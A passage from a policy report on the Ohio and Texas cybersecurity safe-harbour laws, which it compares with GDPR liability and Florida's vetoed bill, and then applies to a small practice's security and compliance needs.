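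To use the defence, a business has to create, maintain and follow a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lists several, including ISO 27001's family of standards and the controls of the non-profit Center for Internet Security. The programme's scale depends on the business's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of tools. These factors resemble those in Article 32 of the GDPR, but the Ohio law also names specific frameworks that an owner can follow.

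A Texas law has applied since September 2025 to businesses with fewer than 250 employees that hold sensitive personal information on computers. It blocks only **exemplary damages**, which a court awards to punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. The business must show that it had implemented and maintained a suitable programme at the time of the breach. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Chapter 542. Cybersecurity Program* (2025) sets three levels:

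| Employees | Level of the programme |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Simplified requirements, including password policies and suitable staff training |
| 20 to 99 | Moderate requirements, including the Center for Internet Security's basic set of controls |
| 100 to 249 | Full compliance with a recognised framework |

If the practice were in Texas, its twelve staff would put it at the lowest level. But another clause requires every programme to conform to a recognised framework, with no exception for the smallest firms. If a court applied that clause literally, the lowest level would be much less simple than it looks. The legislature probably meant the levels to reduce what small firms must do, but a cautious owner would follow the Center's basic controls anyway.

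Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield From Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) reports that class actions have started to target small and midsize businesses, even after breaches that affected relatively few people. The Texas law would not stop such a case, because it shields qualifying firms only from punitive damages and victims can still claim compensation. It may also add little protection for a careful firm. Texas courts generally award punitive damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, and a firm that has maintained a decent security programme is unlikely to be guilty of any of them.

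For a GDPR certificate, a certifier assesses the firm in advance, and the result may influence a regulator's fine. Under the Ohio and Texas laws, the firm needs no certificate but has to prove in court, after the breach, that its programme met the standard. If it succeeds, it gets a definite legal benefit against the people suing it, but not against a regulator. Ohio's defence also does not cover claims for breach of contract, which the practice's business clients might well bring.

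Copying the Texas law would achieve almost nothing in the EU, because the CJEU has held that compensation under the GDPR is meant to make good the damage, not to punish. Ohio's defence is closer to EU law, which already lets a firm defeat a claim by proving that its security was appropriate. An EU version would name a standard for that proof, so the practice would know in advance what it had to show. However, a client could lose a deserved claim if the standard was out of date or too weak for payroll files and passport scans.

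### Whether these laws reward paperwork

Critics fear that firms will write a programme to satisfy a court and then stop improving their security. In 2024, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a bill that would have protected companies and local governments that substantially complied with security standards. In his veto letter, which the law firm Radey (2024) published, he objected that the bill "incentivizes doing the minimum". According to Florida Trend's *Liability Protection*, the bill's sponsor, Mike Giallombardo, replied that full compliance "is nearly impossible", partly because the standards change so often.

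The sponsor's point is fair, but Ohio and Texas deal with changing standards more directly by giving firms at least a year to adopt a new version. Both laws also require firms to follow their written programmes. If a firm's programme required multi-factor authentication but its administrator account lacked it, as DPP Law's did, the firm would struggle to show that it had complied.

The risk of rewarding paperwork is greater at the lowest level in Texas, because password policies and a training session are easy to document but stop only some attacks. These measures may still be an improvement for a firm that has done nothing, and victims keep their right to compensation under the Texas law. Ohio's defence gives firms a stronger incentive but takes more away from victims, so it needs a stricter check of what the firm actually did. Neither state appears to have good evidence on whether its law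 has reduced breaches.

### What each form of help would do for the practice

The table matches the practice's main difficulties with the help that would reduce each one most.

| Difficulty | Most useful help | What the practice would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an impact assessment for staff scoring | The EDPB's template | Find out how the tool calculates a score |
| Choosing basic security measures | A certificate like Cyber Essentials | Decide what more the payroll files and passport scans need |
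| Proving later that its security was adequate | The dated certificate and its answers | Keep evidence that the measures stayed in place and somebody read the alerts |
| Paying for device monitoring | A voucher | Pay after the first year |
| Understanding suppliers' contracts and settings | A shared adviser | Accept terms it cannot negotiate, or change supplier |
| Facing claims after a breach | A defence like Ohio's | Prove that it followed its programme, and deal with the regulator |

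The practice should start with the templates, which are free, then work through the five controls whether or not it pays for a certificate. A shared adviser would be the best use of any money left over, because they could help with several of these difficulties at once.

Suppliers could make the templates much more useful by filling in the parts that only they can answer. The maker of a scoring tool knows which log-in records the tool collects, how long it keeps them and what raises a score. If the maker entered these facts once in the EDPB's impact assessment template and gave the result to 10,000 customers, each customer would have to add only its own reasons, settings and safeguards.
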